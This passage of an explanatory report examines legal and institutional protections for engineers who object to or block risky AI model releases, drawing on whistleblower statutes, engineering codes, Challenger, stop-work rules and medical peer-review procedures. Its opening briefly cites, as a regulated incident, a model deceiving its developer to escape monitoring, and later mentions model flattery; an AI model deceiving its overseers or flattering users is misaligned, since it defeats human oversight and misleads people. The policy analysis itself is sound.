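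The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. An engineer who builds the product's payment system and notices something alarming may have to rely on the older section 1102.5. The law also does not cover reports to journalists or the public, so it would not have protected posts like Coxon's.

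### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates frontier developers much as SB 53 does but has no employee protections. Engineers there may need them less, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers workers in general, already protects those who disclose, object to or refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Under that wording, an engineer in New York who refuses to work on a dangerous but legal release is better protected than one in San Francisco. Courts have not yet shown how they would apply section 740 to an AI model.

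European Union law also concentrates on reporting. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive bans retaliation against people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Employees may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They may go public if nobody acts on their report in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. The last rule might have given Coxon some protection, but not for a general warning about where AI is heading.

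The directive does not create a right to refuse. An older EU directive on workplace safety protects workers who leave their posts in the face of serious and imminent danger. It also lets them act to protect other people if they can't reach their supervisor. Its drafters had factories and building sites in mind, and an engineer in an office can nearly always reach a supervisor. Most European countries, however, require employers to give a good reason for dismissing someone.

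US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report AI risks in good faith and let them recover double their lost pay if they suffered retaliation. The bill was still before Congress when AIWI described it in 2026. The protections AIWI lists cover people who disclose something, so the bill might do little for an engineer who only refuses.

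The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, where the public may never learn what happened. Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration* reports that eight former SpaceX employees recently won the right to stay in court. They say that SpaceX fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged posts. Federal law exempts sexual harassment disputes from forced arbitration, but that exemption does not cover an engineer whose only complaint is about a dangerous model.

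### An engineer in San Francisco

Suppose Ines, the lead tester in the earlier example, works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. The company has said in its published framework that it will not release a model until it has finished testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The test is half finished, and her managers want to launch on Thursday anyway.

| What Ines does | Does the law protect her? | Why |
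|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager that the launch would breach the framework | Yes | She is reporting a suspected violation of SB 53 |
| Tells the attorney general | Yes | The same protection applies |
| Refuses to write that the test is complete | Probably | SB 53 forbids materially false statements about compliance |
| Withholds sign-off until the test is complete | Untested, but she has a good argument | Section 1102.5(c), if the launch really would breach the framework |
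| Withholds sign-off after the model has passed every required test | Probably not | No law requires the company to wait |
| Posts the unfinished results online | Probably not | SB 53 does not cover disclosure to the public |

The fifth row describes the engineer who would most need a veto. The model has met every written requirement, but Ines still thinks it is dangerous. SB 53 protects her if she warns her manager of a specific risk of catastrophe, but it probably does not protect her decision to withhold approval. The company could say that it is dismissing her for refusing to do her job, not for her warning, and a court would have to decide which was the real reason.

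Ines should therefore put her reasons in writing before she refuses, and name the part of the framework she thinks the launch would breach. Saying only "I'm not comfortable with this" would give her very little protection, even if she turned out to be right about the model.

Winning a lawsuit could bring Ines compensation or her job back, probably years later, but it would not delay the launch. Her manager could give the sign-off to someone else on Wednesday. If that were unlawful retaliation, she would have a claim against the company, but its customers would still be using the model.

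## What do engineering codes and stop-work rules give an engineer who says no?

The court that ruled against Grace Pierce thought the Hippocratic oath too general to decide whether a doctor could refuse to work on a particular drug. Engineering societies have written more specific rules about unsafe work. Most of these rules require an engineer to warn somebody, and some forbid her to approve the work, but her approval has legal force only where the law calls for a licensed engineer. Factories, oil rigs and government agencies have tried procedures that let workers stop an operation, or challenge a decision while there is still time to change it.

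### Four codes of ethics

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) deals most directly with an engineer who has been overruled. If this happens in circumstances that "endanger life or property", she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. She may therefore have to report the danger outside the company, but she doesn't have to stop working. A stricter rule covers plans that don't meet engineering standards. She may not complete, sign or seal them, and if the client insists, she must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

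The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, comes closest to discussing a model release. ACM (2018) advises in a passage on security that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". Its guidance on machine learning is firmer, and says that if a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, its makers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves, or not deploy it. A company can nearly always promise to keep reassessing, so this would forbid few launches. ACM also says that a professional's own ethical judgment "should be the final guide" in deciding whether to take on an assignment, which is about as close as any of these codes comes to a right of refusal.

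ACM wrote a separate code for software engineers in 1999 with IEEE, an international society of engineers. Under the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe and it passes appropriate tests. A tester who is unsure should therefore withhold approval, and the people who want to launch have to convince her. OpenAI's testers probably could not have approved the GPT-4o update under this standard, but their approval wasn't required. Under the same code, managers should not ask for anything that breaches it or punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. But all these duties apply only "as appropriate", so people can dispute when they apply.

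IEEE has a shorter code for all its members. They agree to put public safety first, to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public, and not to retaliate against people who report violations. The code does not require them to refuse unsafe work.

| Code | Duty when work seems unsafe | Who can enforce it | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Notify the employer and other authorities if overruled; never seal substandard plans | The society; state boards enforce their own, often similar, rules | Expulsion, or loss of licence under a state's rules |
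| ACM | Report risks; consider not building or deploying the system | ACM, against members | Expulsion |
| Joint software code | Approve only with a well-founded belief that the software is safe; disclose dangers | No body named in the code | None stated |
| IEEE | Disclose dangers promptly | IEEE, against members | Loss of membership |

None of these societies can stop a release, and they are slow even to punish a member. Under the procedures in force in 2022, ACM aimed to finish a preliminary inquiry within six months of deciding to act on a complaint. If the case then went to the full Council, three-quarters of all Council members had to agree on any penalty. ACM could also decline a complaint if another organisation had a more substantial interest in the dispute, as an engineer's employer usually would. An executive who launched a dangerous model may not belong to any of these societies,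 and one who did might at worst lose his membership.

IEEE disciplines members for breaching its code, but it has been less willing to help members who get into trouble for following it. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension for breaching the section on treating people fairly and with respect, which is unrelated to dangerous products. In IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, a group of volunteers complained that from about 2000 IEEE had barred its ethics committee from giving members advice or support. The group says in ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV* that the board restored both in November 2017.

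### Why a seal can stop a bridge

A licensed engineer who thinks a structure is unsafe can refuse to seal the plans, that is, to stamp them with their name and licence number. According to the New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures*, a professional engineer or another authorised professional must thoroughly review and seal the plans before anyone puts up a building.

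NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template that the national council of licensing boards offers to American states, sets out the rules that give an engineer's stamp its force. It makes practising engineering without a licence a crime. A state board grants the licence, so an employer can't take it away. The board can suspend or revoke it for negligence, knowingly signing false statements, or sealing work that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised.

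Suppose Marek, a structural engineer, won't seal the plans for a footbridge because he thinks one joint is too weak. His manager can fire him, but the plans will still need a seal. An unlicensed colleague can't provide one, and another licensed engineer can't stamp the drawings without reviewing them. In Alabama, for instance, a seal means that the engineer prepared the document, supervised its preparation, or reviewed it deeply enough to take responsibility for it, according to a survey of state rules by Garrison and James, two lawyers at Baker Donelson. The second engineer would have to check the joint, and would risk her own licence if she sealed the plans and Marek turned out to be right.

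In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people, and Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the structural design.

The bridge can go ahead once a competent colleague disagrees with Marek and accepts the consequences, so his power is not quite a personal veto. If he is mistaken, he can delay a safe bridge but can't prevent it. But a determined client may keep asking engineers until it finds one who is careless or desperate for the fee.

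Many states also exempt engineers from licensing if they design products their own employer manufactures. The people who design cars and washing machines therefore mostly work without a licence or a seal, as software engineers do.

### Why software has no seal

The United States briefly had a licensing exam for software engineers. It began in 2013, and NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas licensing board helped develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 people took it across five sittings, and 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES dropped the exam after April 2019.

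IEEE-USA InSight blamed the low turnout partly on a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, because many good programmers had the wrong background for it. Surely a bigger reason was that hardly anyone needed the licence. Structural engineers take the exam because nobody can build from unsealed plans, but no state requires a licensed engineer's seal before a company releases a model.

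A legislature could change that, but a licensed engineer would need a standard to check the model against. Marek can compare his joint with published loads and strengths, but developers have no comparable standard for how often a model may deceive its users. Without one, a seal would certify little more than the engineer's opinion. So when Ines withholds her sign-off, her manager can appoint a new lead tester, who would not risk a licence by signing.

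### An experiment with the ACM code

A code without legal force might still change what engineers decide. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

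Everyone then answered 11 questions about dilemmas such as how much user data to collect and whether to report a problem. Each question offered two courses of action and an "unsure" option. The code made no statistically significant difference to any answer for either students or professionals.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 27 percentage points on a question, so it would probably have missed the effect of a code that swayed one developer in ten. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, which may have narrowed the gap. Participants stated what they would do, without a manager in the room. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that codes reduced unethical choices.

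One question in the study by McNamara and colleagues resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's pollution only during official tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would build such software, and the other students were significantly more willing. Knowing about a disaster may influence decisions more than reading a principle does, but the researchers did not randomly choose who knew the story, and those students may have differed from the rest in other ways.

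Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) argue in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* that codes are too vague to guide developers, who can pick whichever principle suits them. They also think managers should decide whether to build a product and developers should concentrate on how to build it. That division works badly for a model release, because the most important facts often emerge in testing, long after managers have made the business decision. Gogoll and colleagues still say that an engineer who notices a major overlooked problem has a duty to raise it.

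A code may be more useful to an engineer who has already decided to refuse, because "I can't approve this under my profession's code" is easier to say to a manager than "I don't like it". The experiment did not test this use of a code.

### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that freezing weather would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier launch. NASA officials strongly challenged their evidence, which was incomplete because gas had also leaked past the seals on a much warmer flight.

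NASA would not launch Challenger without Thiokol's approval. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter, reports that Joseph Kilminster, the company's vice-president for shuttle programmes, would sign only if Robert Lund, the head of engineering, agreed. Lund repeated his objections. Jerald Mason, a more senior executive, then told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and Lund changed his mind. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

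Mason had looked at the evidence again and decided that the seals should hold, but nobody had run a new test. The engineers later testified that they normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove that it wasn't.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it over. The NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead never heard about the engineers' objections. Thiokol could stop a launch by withholding its sign-off, but the people who controlled the sign-off also had to keep an important customer happy, and they could bypass anyone who refused.

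### Dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

NASA strengthened its rules for dissent after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage that later destroyed it. Under the agency's formal dissent process, a team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it or ask a higher authority to review it. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is told about it. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. If time is short, the two sides can make their case in person and do the paperwork afterwards.

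In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overrode them. They put their reasons on record but did not try to block the flight, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew who disagreed with him and why.

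The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two procedures for staff who disagree. An employee who declines to approve a document can attach her reasons, and managers must answer them in writing. This procedure would have made it much harder to remove the reviewers' recommendation on Bard. An employee can also file a "differing professional opinion" against an established position. A panel studies the opinion, and it includes someone from a list the employee suggests. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

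Michael Peck, the commission's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The commission rejected his opinion and his appeal more than a year later, and the plant kept running throughout. Staff usually file only a handful of these opinions a year. That could mean that they settle most disagreements informally, or that few think filing one is worth months of work and a quarrel with their managers.

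### Toyota's cord

Workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord, or in some plants press a button, when they notice a problem. The line keeps moving while a light and a tune call the team leader, who has until the car reaches the end of that work station, usually less than a minute, to help fix the problem. If they succeed, the leader cancels the alarm. Otherwise that section of the line stops.

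In one widely quoted comparison from the 2000s, workers at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs about twice a week. These figures come from the press rather than a careful study, but even a large error would leave an enormous gap between two plants with much the same equipment.

The workers themselves don't seem to explain the difference. General Motors closed a plant in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. It reopened the plant with Toyota in 1984 and rehired mostly the same people. The plant's quality soon ranked among the best in General Motors. John Shook, who worked on the venture for Toyota, recalled that American managers were amazed that Toyota would give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota's managers replied that they meant to make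 it an obligation.

### Stop-work authority offshore

Stop-work authority lets any worker halt an operation they believe is dangerous until someone has reviewed it. Since 2013, federal rules have required it on offshore oil and gas facilities in American waters. Everyone there may stop work or decline a task, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Others must comply immediately. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger is over, and someone must write that decision down.

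The government introduced the rule after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. Yet the crew already had stop-work authority under company policy. A few hours before the explosion, they should have concluded from the readings of a pressure test that the well was not sealed. They discussed the readings, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks earlier, 46% thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But fear may not have been decisive that night, because the crew would have seen no reason to stop work if they believed the well was safe.

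There seems to be no reliable public count of how often offshore workers use stop-work authority. The nearest evidence is a 2010 survey by the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, of more than 2,600 employees in several industries, including oil and gas. Respondents said they stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. They often held back because they expected the other person to become defensive or angry. The consultancy sells training in how to step in, so it had an interest in finding a problem, but respondents may also have overstated how often they stepped in, so the true figure could be even lower.

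### Why workers use some rules and ignore others

| Procedure | What it stops | Time to an answer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's cord | One section of the line, if the problem persists | About a minute | Constant |
| Offshore stop-work authority | The dangerous task | Until the person in charge judges it safe | Not reliably known |
| NASA's formal dissent | Nothing automatically | Depends on the urgency and the number of appeals | Rare |
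| Nuclear regulator's differing opinions | Nothing automatically | Months | A handful a year |

Problems on a car line are also far more common than disputes about nuclear safety, so people would use these procedures at different rates even if they were equally good. But the cost of stopping matters a great deal. Suppose that a dangerous model would do $400 million of harm and that each day's delay costs its developer $2 million. A one-day pause is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.5%. A 30-day pause costs $60 million, so the chance has to be above 15%. A tester who puts the chance at 3% can justify a one-day pause but not a 30-day one, so she will probably say nothing if the company's only procedure takes a month.

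A quick review also limits the harm of a mistaken objection, because a false alarm delays the company by only a day. It works only if someone qualified is available to answer. Toyota's team leader fills that role, but Robbie Miller had nobody like that at Uber.

How workers see colleagues treated after objecting matters more to them than written promises against retaliation. Thiokol took McDonald off his job after he testified about the Challenger launch, and restored him only when members of Congress threatened the company's contracts. Other engineers there could see the risk of speaking up, whatever the company's policy was. When a worker on Toyota's line signals a problem, the team leader comes to help, and the worker doesn't need legal protection.

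Habit may be the hardest of these things to copy. A Toyota worker has pulled the cord for many minor problems, such as loose bolts, before he has to pull it for a serious one, and his team leader is used to responding. A rig worker may use stop-work authority for the first time in a dangerous situation, in front of a supervisor who has never seen anyone use it.

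## What can medicine's rules on refusal and stopping teach?

Hospitals separate three powers that are easy to confuse. A nurse can refuse to take part in care that she thinks is unsafe. In some intensive care units, she can also stop a doctor who skips a hygiene step. Some activities, such as experiments on patients, can't legally happen until a particular person or committee approves them. Most of medicine's written rules are about refusal, but a peer veto over a model release would be much more like stopping a colleague or withholding a required approval.

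| Power | Example | What it stops | Who can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to take part | A nurse turns down work she isn't trained for | Her own work | A colleague who accepts it |
| Stopping a colleague | A nurse halts a doctor who has skipped a step | The procedure | The same doctor, after doing the step |
| Withholding a required approval | A pharmacist won't fill a prescription | The sale at that counter | Another pharmacist |
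| Withholding a required approval | An ethics board rejects a study | The study | Nobody, until the board approves |

### What the codes ask of a doctor or nurse

Medical codes rank the patient above the employer. The American Medical Association's code requires a doctor caring for a patient to "regard responsibility to the patient as paramount". Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors who think patients are at serious risk to act promptly, by fixing the problem if they can and reporting it if they can't.

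The codes also limit refusal, because a sick person may have nobody else to treat them. American doctors may decline some treatments for reasons of conscience, but not in an emergency. The American Nurses Association lets nurses refuse too, as long as they don't abandon the patient. The 2015 edition of its code warned that refusing might still have consequences at work.

In Texas a nurse can lose her licence for accepting unsafe work. The state's nursing board requires nurses to accept only assignments that take account of patients' safety and suit their training, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An order from a manager or doctor does not excuse a nurse from this duty. A nurse whose supervisor gives her too many patients therefore risks her licence if she accepts. She may lose her job if she refuses, and walking out would leave the patients without a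 nurse.

### Safe Harbor in Texas

In Texas, a registered nurse can use a procedure called Safe Harbor if, for example, a supervisor tells her to look after twelve patients overnight and she thinks that is too many.

Rosa has to invoke Safe Harbor before she starts. She writes her supervisor a short note on who asked her to do what, when and where, and why she objects. If the patients can't wait, she can say it aloud, and the supervisor must write it down for both of them to sign. She then normally works the shift and hands in a fuller account before she goes home. She should refuse outright if the work is criminal or unprofessional, such as falsifying a record, or if she lacks the basic skills for it and would put patients at unjustifiable risk.

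A committee of Rosa's peers then decides whether the assignment violated a nurse's duty to patients. At least three-quarters of its members are nurses, and only registered nurses vote on a registered nurse's case. Nobody with power over Rosa's job may sit on the committee, and her supervisor may appear only as a witness. The committee has 14 days from when Rosa invoked Safe Harbor to complete its review, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities* (2020). The chief nurse then has 48 hours to tell Rosa what the committee found and whether the chief nurse agrees. If the chief nurse disagrees, she must record her reasons.

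If Rosa had a reasonable basis for her request, her employer can't punish her for making it, whatever the committee decides. The nursing board can't discipline her for working the shift while she waited for an answer. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025), an employer can't use a contract to take these rights away.

Rosa has less protection if she refuses the shift. Her employer must consider the committee's finding before disciplining her for refusing, but a nurse administrator who believes in good faith that the finding is wrong doesn't have to follow it. If the dispute is over whether a doctor's order was medically reasonable, the hospital's medical staff or medical director decides that question instead of her peers.

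Safe Harbor mainly protects the nurse and makes the hospital answer her in writing. It doesn't stop anything by itself. It can help with staffing, because the same shortage will probably recur next week and the hospital can act on the finding by then. It would help much less with a one-off decision. If Ines, the lead tester in the earlier example, invoked a similar rule on Monday, her company would launch the coding assistant on Thursday, and the committee's answer could come eleven days after the launch.

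New Mexico passed a similar law in 2019. The New Mexico Legislature's *The Safe Harbor For Nurses Survey, One Year Later* reports responses from 463 nurses during the Covid pandemic. Only 52% had heard of the law, and 25% said their employer had explained it to them. About 21% said that they or a colleague had been in a situation that justified invoking it, but only 8% said that they or a colleague had done so.

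Some of the nurses' comments suggest why. One wrote, "Are you kidding, we would lose our jobs," and another said that a supervisor had laughed at the attempt. Of those who answered a question about retaliation, 6% reported some, 31% reported none and the rest didn't know. Any nurse in the state could fill in the survey, so it may have attracted the angriest ones. Still, the legal right can't be protecting many nurses if half of them have never heard of it.

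### Stopping a doctor in Michigan

A central venous catheter is a tube that runs into a large vein, often near the heart. Bacteria that enter the body with it can kill the patient. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues cited an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units, with up to 28,000 deaths, in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006).

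A project in Michigan asked hospital staff to follow five steps when using catheters: wash their hands, cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible, and take out catheters the patient no longer needed. Hospitals put the supplies on one cart and gave staff a checklist. If the person inserting the catheter skipped a step, staff were to stop them, except in an emergency.

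The project covered 103 intensive care units, nearly all of them in Michigan, and the researchers compared infections before and after each unit began. They counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half of the units had no infections in that period. The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after about a year and a half. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction.

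The study can't show that nurses' power to stop doctors produced these results, though they are often explained that way, because that power was one part of a large package. Besides the cart and the checklist, the units got training, daily discussions about removing catheters and regular reports of their own infection rates, and they started a broader programme to improve their safety culture. Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts separately. They had nobody watching the insertions, so they don't know how often staff followed the steps, and they did not report how often anyone stopped a doctor.

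The researchers also could not assign units at random, because hospitals chose when to start. Of the 103 units, 48 had no figures from before the project. The missing figures probably didn't create the result, since the fall was even larger, at 85%, in the 53 units with complete records.

An earlier project in one surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital shows more clearly what nurses did. It used a similar package, which explicitly empowered nurses to stop an insertion (Berenholtz and colleagues, 2004). In the first month, nurses filled in the checklist for 38 insertions and intervened in 12. Infections in the unit eventually fell to zero, but they also fell a good deal in the comparison unit.

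A doctor who knows that the nurse will stop him if he skips a step has a reason to do all five, and then she rarely needs to stop him. So a low number of stops could mean that the nurse's power is working well or that nobody dares to use it. The same would be true of a low number of vetoes at an AI company.

Other hospitals' experience suggests that it matters to have a second person check the work. Papadimos, Hensely and colleagues (2008), in *Intensivist supervision of resident-placed central venous catheters*, describe a teaching hospital in Ohio that made sterile barriers compulsory in 2003 but did not have specialists supervise catheter insertions until later. They concluded that this supervision was important in getting staff to use the barriers. In *Effectiveness of enhanced check during acute phase*, a study of six units, nurses checked insertions and doctors checked the later care.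 Infections fell from 10.24 to 6.33 per 1,000 catheter-days. Both studies compared one period with another, so other things may also have changed between the periods.

### The attempt to repeat it in England

England tried to repeat the result between 2009 and 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, but the rate had already been falling and did not fall any faster after units received the training. The programme's own evaluators thought most of the improvement was probably part of a longer trend. Units also differed widely in how they detected and reported infections, which makes the figures less reliable.

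Researchers who spent time in the units learned more about what had gone wrong. In *Explaining Matching Michigan*, they classed 11 of the 17 participating units they studied as "Low Impact". The main response in those units, and sometimes the only one, was to set up a data collection system. The recommended hygiene practices were already widespread, even in two units outside the programme, so there was less to improve. English hospitals had also been through years of government campaigns against infection, and many staff saw the programme as another of these.

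Michigan's package may therefore have worked because staff there often skipped the steps and wanted to change that. If an AI company copied the rule about stopping but its staff saw it as another form to fill in, the result would probably be closer to England's.

### Approvals that the law requires

Under US federal rules, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug such as an opioid must have a legitimate medical purpose, and the pharmacist who fills the prescription has "a corresponding responsibility". A pharmacist who knowingly fills a sham prescription can be prosecuted and lose her licence. Refusing to fill a prescription is like a structural engineer's refusal to seal a drawing, and it has the same weakness, since the customer can try another pharmacy.

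An employer can also weaken a legal power like this without taking it away. In January 2025 the US Justice Department accused Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, of pressing its pharmacists to fill prescriptions without enough time to check them. Walgreens agreed that April to pay $350 million, without admitting liability. A tester who can formally veto a model but has only two hours to review it would be in much the same position.

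Ethics boards hold a power close to a peer veto. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most medical research on people before it starts. It has at least five members, including a non-scientist and somebody from outside the institution, and many of the rest are usually researchers there. Under federal rules, the institution's leaders may not overrule the board's rejection of a study, though they may block a study it has approved. The board can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. Researchers often complain that these boards are slow and fussy about harmless studies, but universities and drug companies have worked under them for decades.

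While a large drug trial is running, a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians often watches the results. The committee can see who got the drug and who got the placebo, but the company running the trial can't. The committee advises the company, which decides whether to continue the trial. In December 2006, one such committee told Pfizer that 82 people taking its heart drug torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the comparison group, in a trial of about 15,000 people. Pfizer stopped the trial within a day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million. Advisory committees may be able to have this much effect because a company that ignored such advice would find it very hard to justify its decision to regulators and juries.

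These committees usually agree in advance on what would justify stopping. If a drug has no effect and analysts check the data five times at the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 14% chance of wrongly finding an effect at least once. The committees therefore set stricter thresholds for the early checks. A developer who reruns a failed safety test could make the opposite mistake and miss a real danger. A dangerous model that fails a noisy test 70% of the time has about an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

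The most famous refusal in American medicine came from a regulator, Frances Kelsey, who joined the Food and Drug Administration in August 1960. The next month she received an application from the Merrell company to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the safety data were poor and told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly. Merrell contacted her and her superiors about 50 times, but her superiors backed her.

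Kelsey did not know at first that thalidomide harmed unborn babies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in adults who took it. She then asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy, which the company couldn't do. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. There were about 17 known cases in the United States.

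She could hold out for so long because Merrell had to show that the drug was safe, whereas the Challenger engineers had to prove that a launch was dangerous. But she could block only sales. Merrell had already given the tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research, and the doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients. The law barely regulated such trials until 1962, when Congress tightened it and also ended automatic approval. A veto that covered only a model's public release would leave a similar gap.

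Strict approval can also harm patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun earlier. People who die waiting for a drug to be approved are much harder to count than people harmed by a bad one, so regulators may well be too cautious.

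### Overriding AI tools in hospitals

Doctors and nurses increasingly work with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate or recommends what to do about it. In a 2024 National Nurses United survey of 2,300 members, 29% said they could not override an AI tool with their own judgement, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The union campaigns against such tools, so its members may not be typical.

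Congress had passed no major law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). One bill, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), would require employers to let health professionals override an AI system's output when they judge that overriding is right for the patient, and would forbid punishing them for it. It would limit how employers share data on how often a particular person overrides the system, making it harder to pressure people who do so often. Employers would also need an advisory committee on these tools with at least as many ordinary staff as managers.

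California now protects clinicians' judgement when they use software, but not their disagreement with it. In September 2026 the governor signed AB 1979. The July version required health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals could still exercise independent judgement when software informs their care, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, on what happens when a clinician overrides the software or fails to.

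That bill would have required hospitals to tell staff that they may override the software, according to the official summary *AB 2575* (California Assembly, 2026). If a tool harmed a patient, the bill would also have barred its developer and the hospital from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden it, according to another California Assembly analysis. Associations of doctors and hospitals opposed the bill. Without a ban on that defence, a right to override can easily turn into a duty to catch every mistake the software makes. Similarly, a company could blame a tester with a veto for any dangerous model that she let through.

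Some nurses have won these rights through their unions. In February 2026, after a strike of over a month, more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals approved a contract that included limits on AI (HealthDay, 2026). The socialist website WSWS (2026), which attacked the deal as too weak, described a clause that lets nurses use their own judgement when they disagree with an AI recommendation.

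A nurse who overrides a software recommendation protects only one patient. If the software is wrong about thousands of people, somebody has to switch it off. The University of Michigan's hospital did that in April 2020, when Covid changed its mix of patients and a tool for detecting sepsis began producing spurious alerts. Nurses at Mission Hospital in North Carolina may have a collective veto over deployment. Their union says their 2024 contract bars the hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to Healthcare Brew. The hospital did not comment, and there is no public account of the union using the veto.

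### How far the comparison holds

Medical staff have licences that their employers don't control. A manager can't tell a nurse to ignore the nursing board, and a hospital can't replace her with an unlicensed person. An AI company couldn't create a licensing system like this by itself, but it could already copy most of Safe Harbor, the Texas process for nurses, including the short written note, the peer panel that excludes the manager and the deadline for an answer. The company would need a much shorter deadline than Texas allows, or a rule that the launch waits for the panel's decision.

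The Michigan checklist used steps that anyone in the room could see. A nurse could point out that a doctor hadn't washed his hands without claiming to know more medicine than he did. Before a model release, it is just as easy to check whether every required test finished, whether the version about to be released is the one the testers examined, and whether the people making the decision have the reviewers' own words in front of them. A company could let any tester stop a launch over a skipped step, and a false alarm would usually take minutes to clear up. Such a check might have preserved the recommendation that allegedly disappeared from the evaluation of Bard. But a checklist can't settle a difference of judgement, such as the testers' unease about GPT-4o or Grace Pierce's dispute with Ortho.

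Doctors and nurses mostly make decisions about one patient at a time, so a wrong refusal or approval does limited damage. A model release can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, which makes both mistakes more harmful. But refusal is in one way easier to justify at an AI company, because a nurse who walks off a ward may leave patients without care, while customers can usually keep using the old model if the new one is a week late.

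Developers can make a release more like a drug trial by starting with a small group of users. OpenAI's A/B tests already come close, but they lack an independent committee that watches the results and a stopping threshold that the company sets in advance. A developer could add both. This should work well for common problems that show up quickly, such as flattery.

A trial would do little about rare harms. If 10,000 people try a model and none comes to serious harm, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Among 500 million users, that could still mean up to 150,000 people. Some dangers wouldn't show up in a trial at all, because the rare person who wants help with a biological weapon probably won't be in the test group. For those dangers, a tester has only laboratory tests and her own judgement.

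## How many people should it take to block a release?

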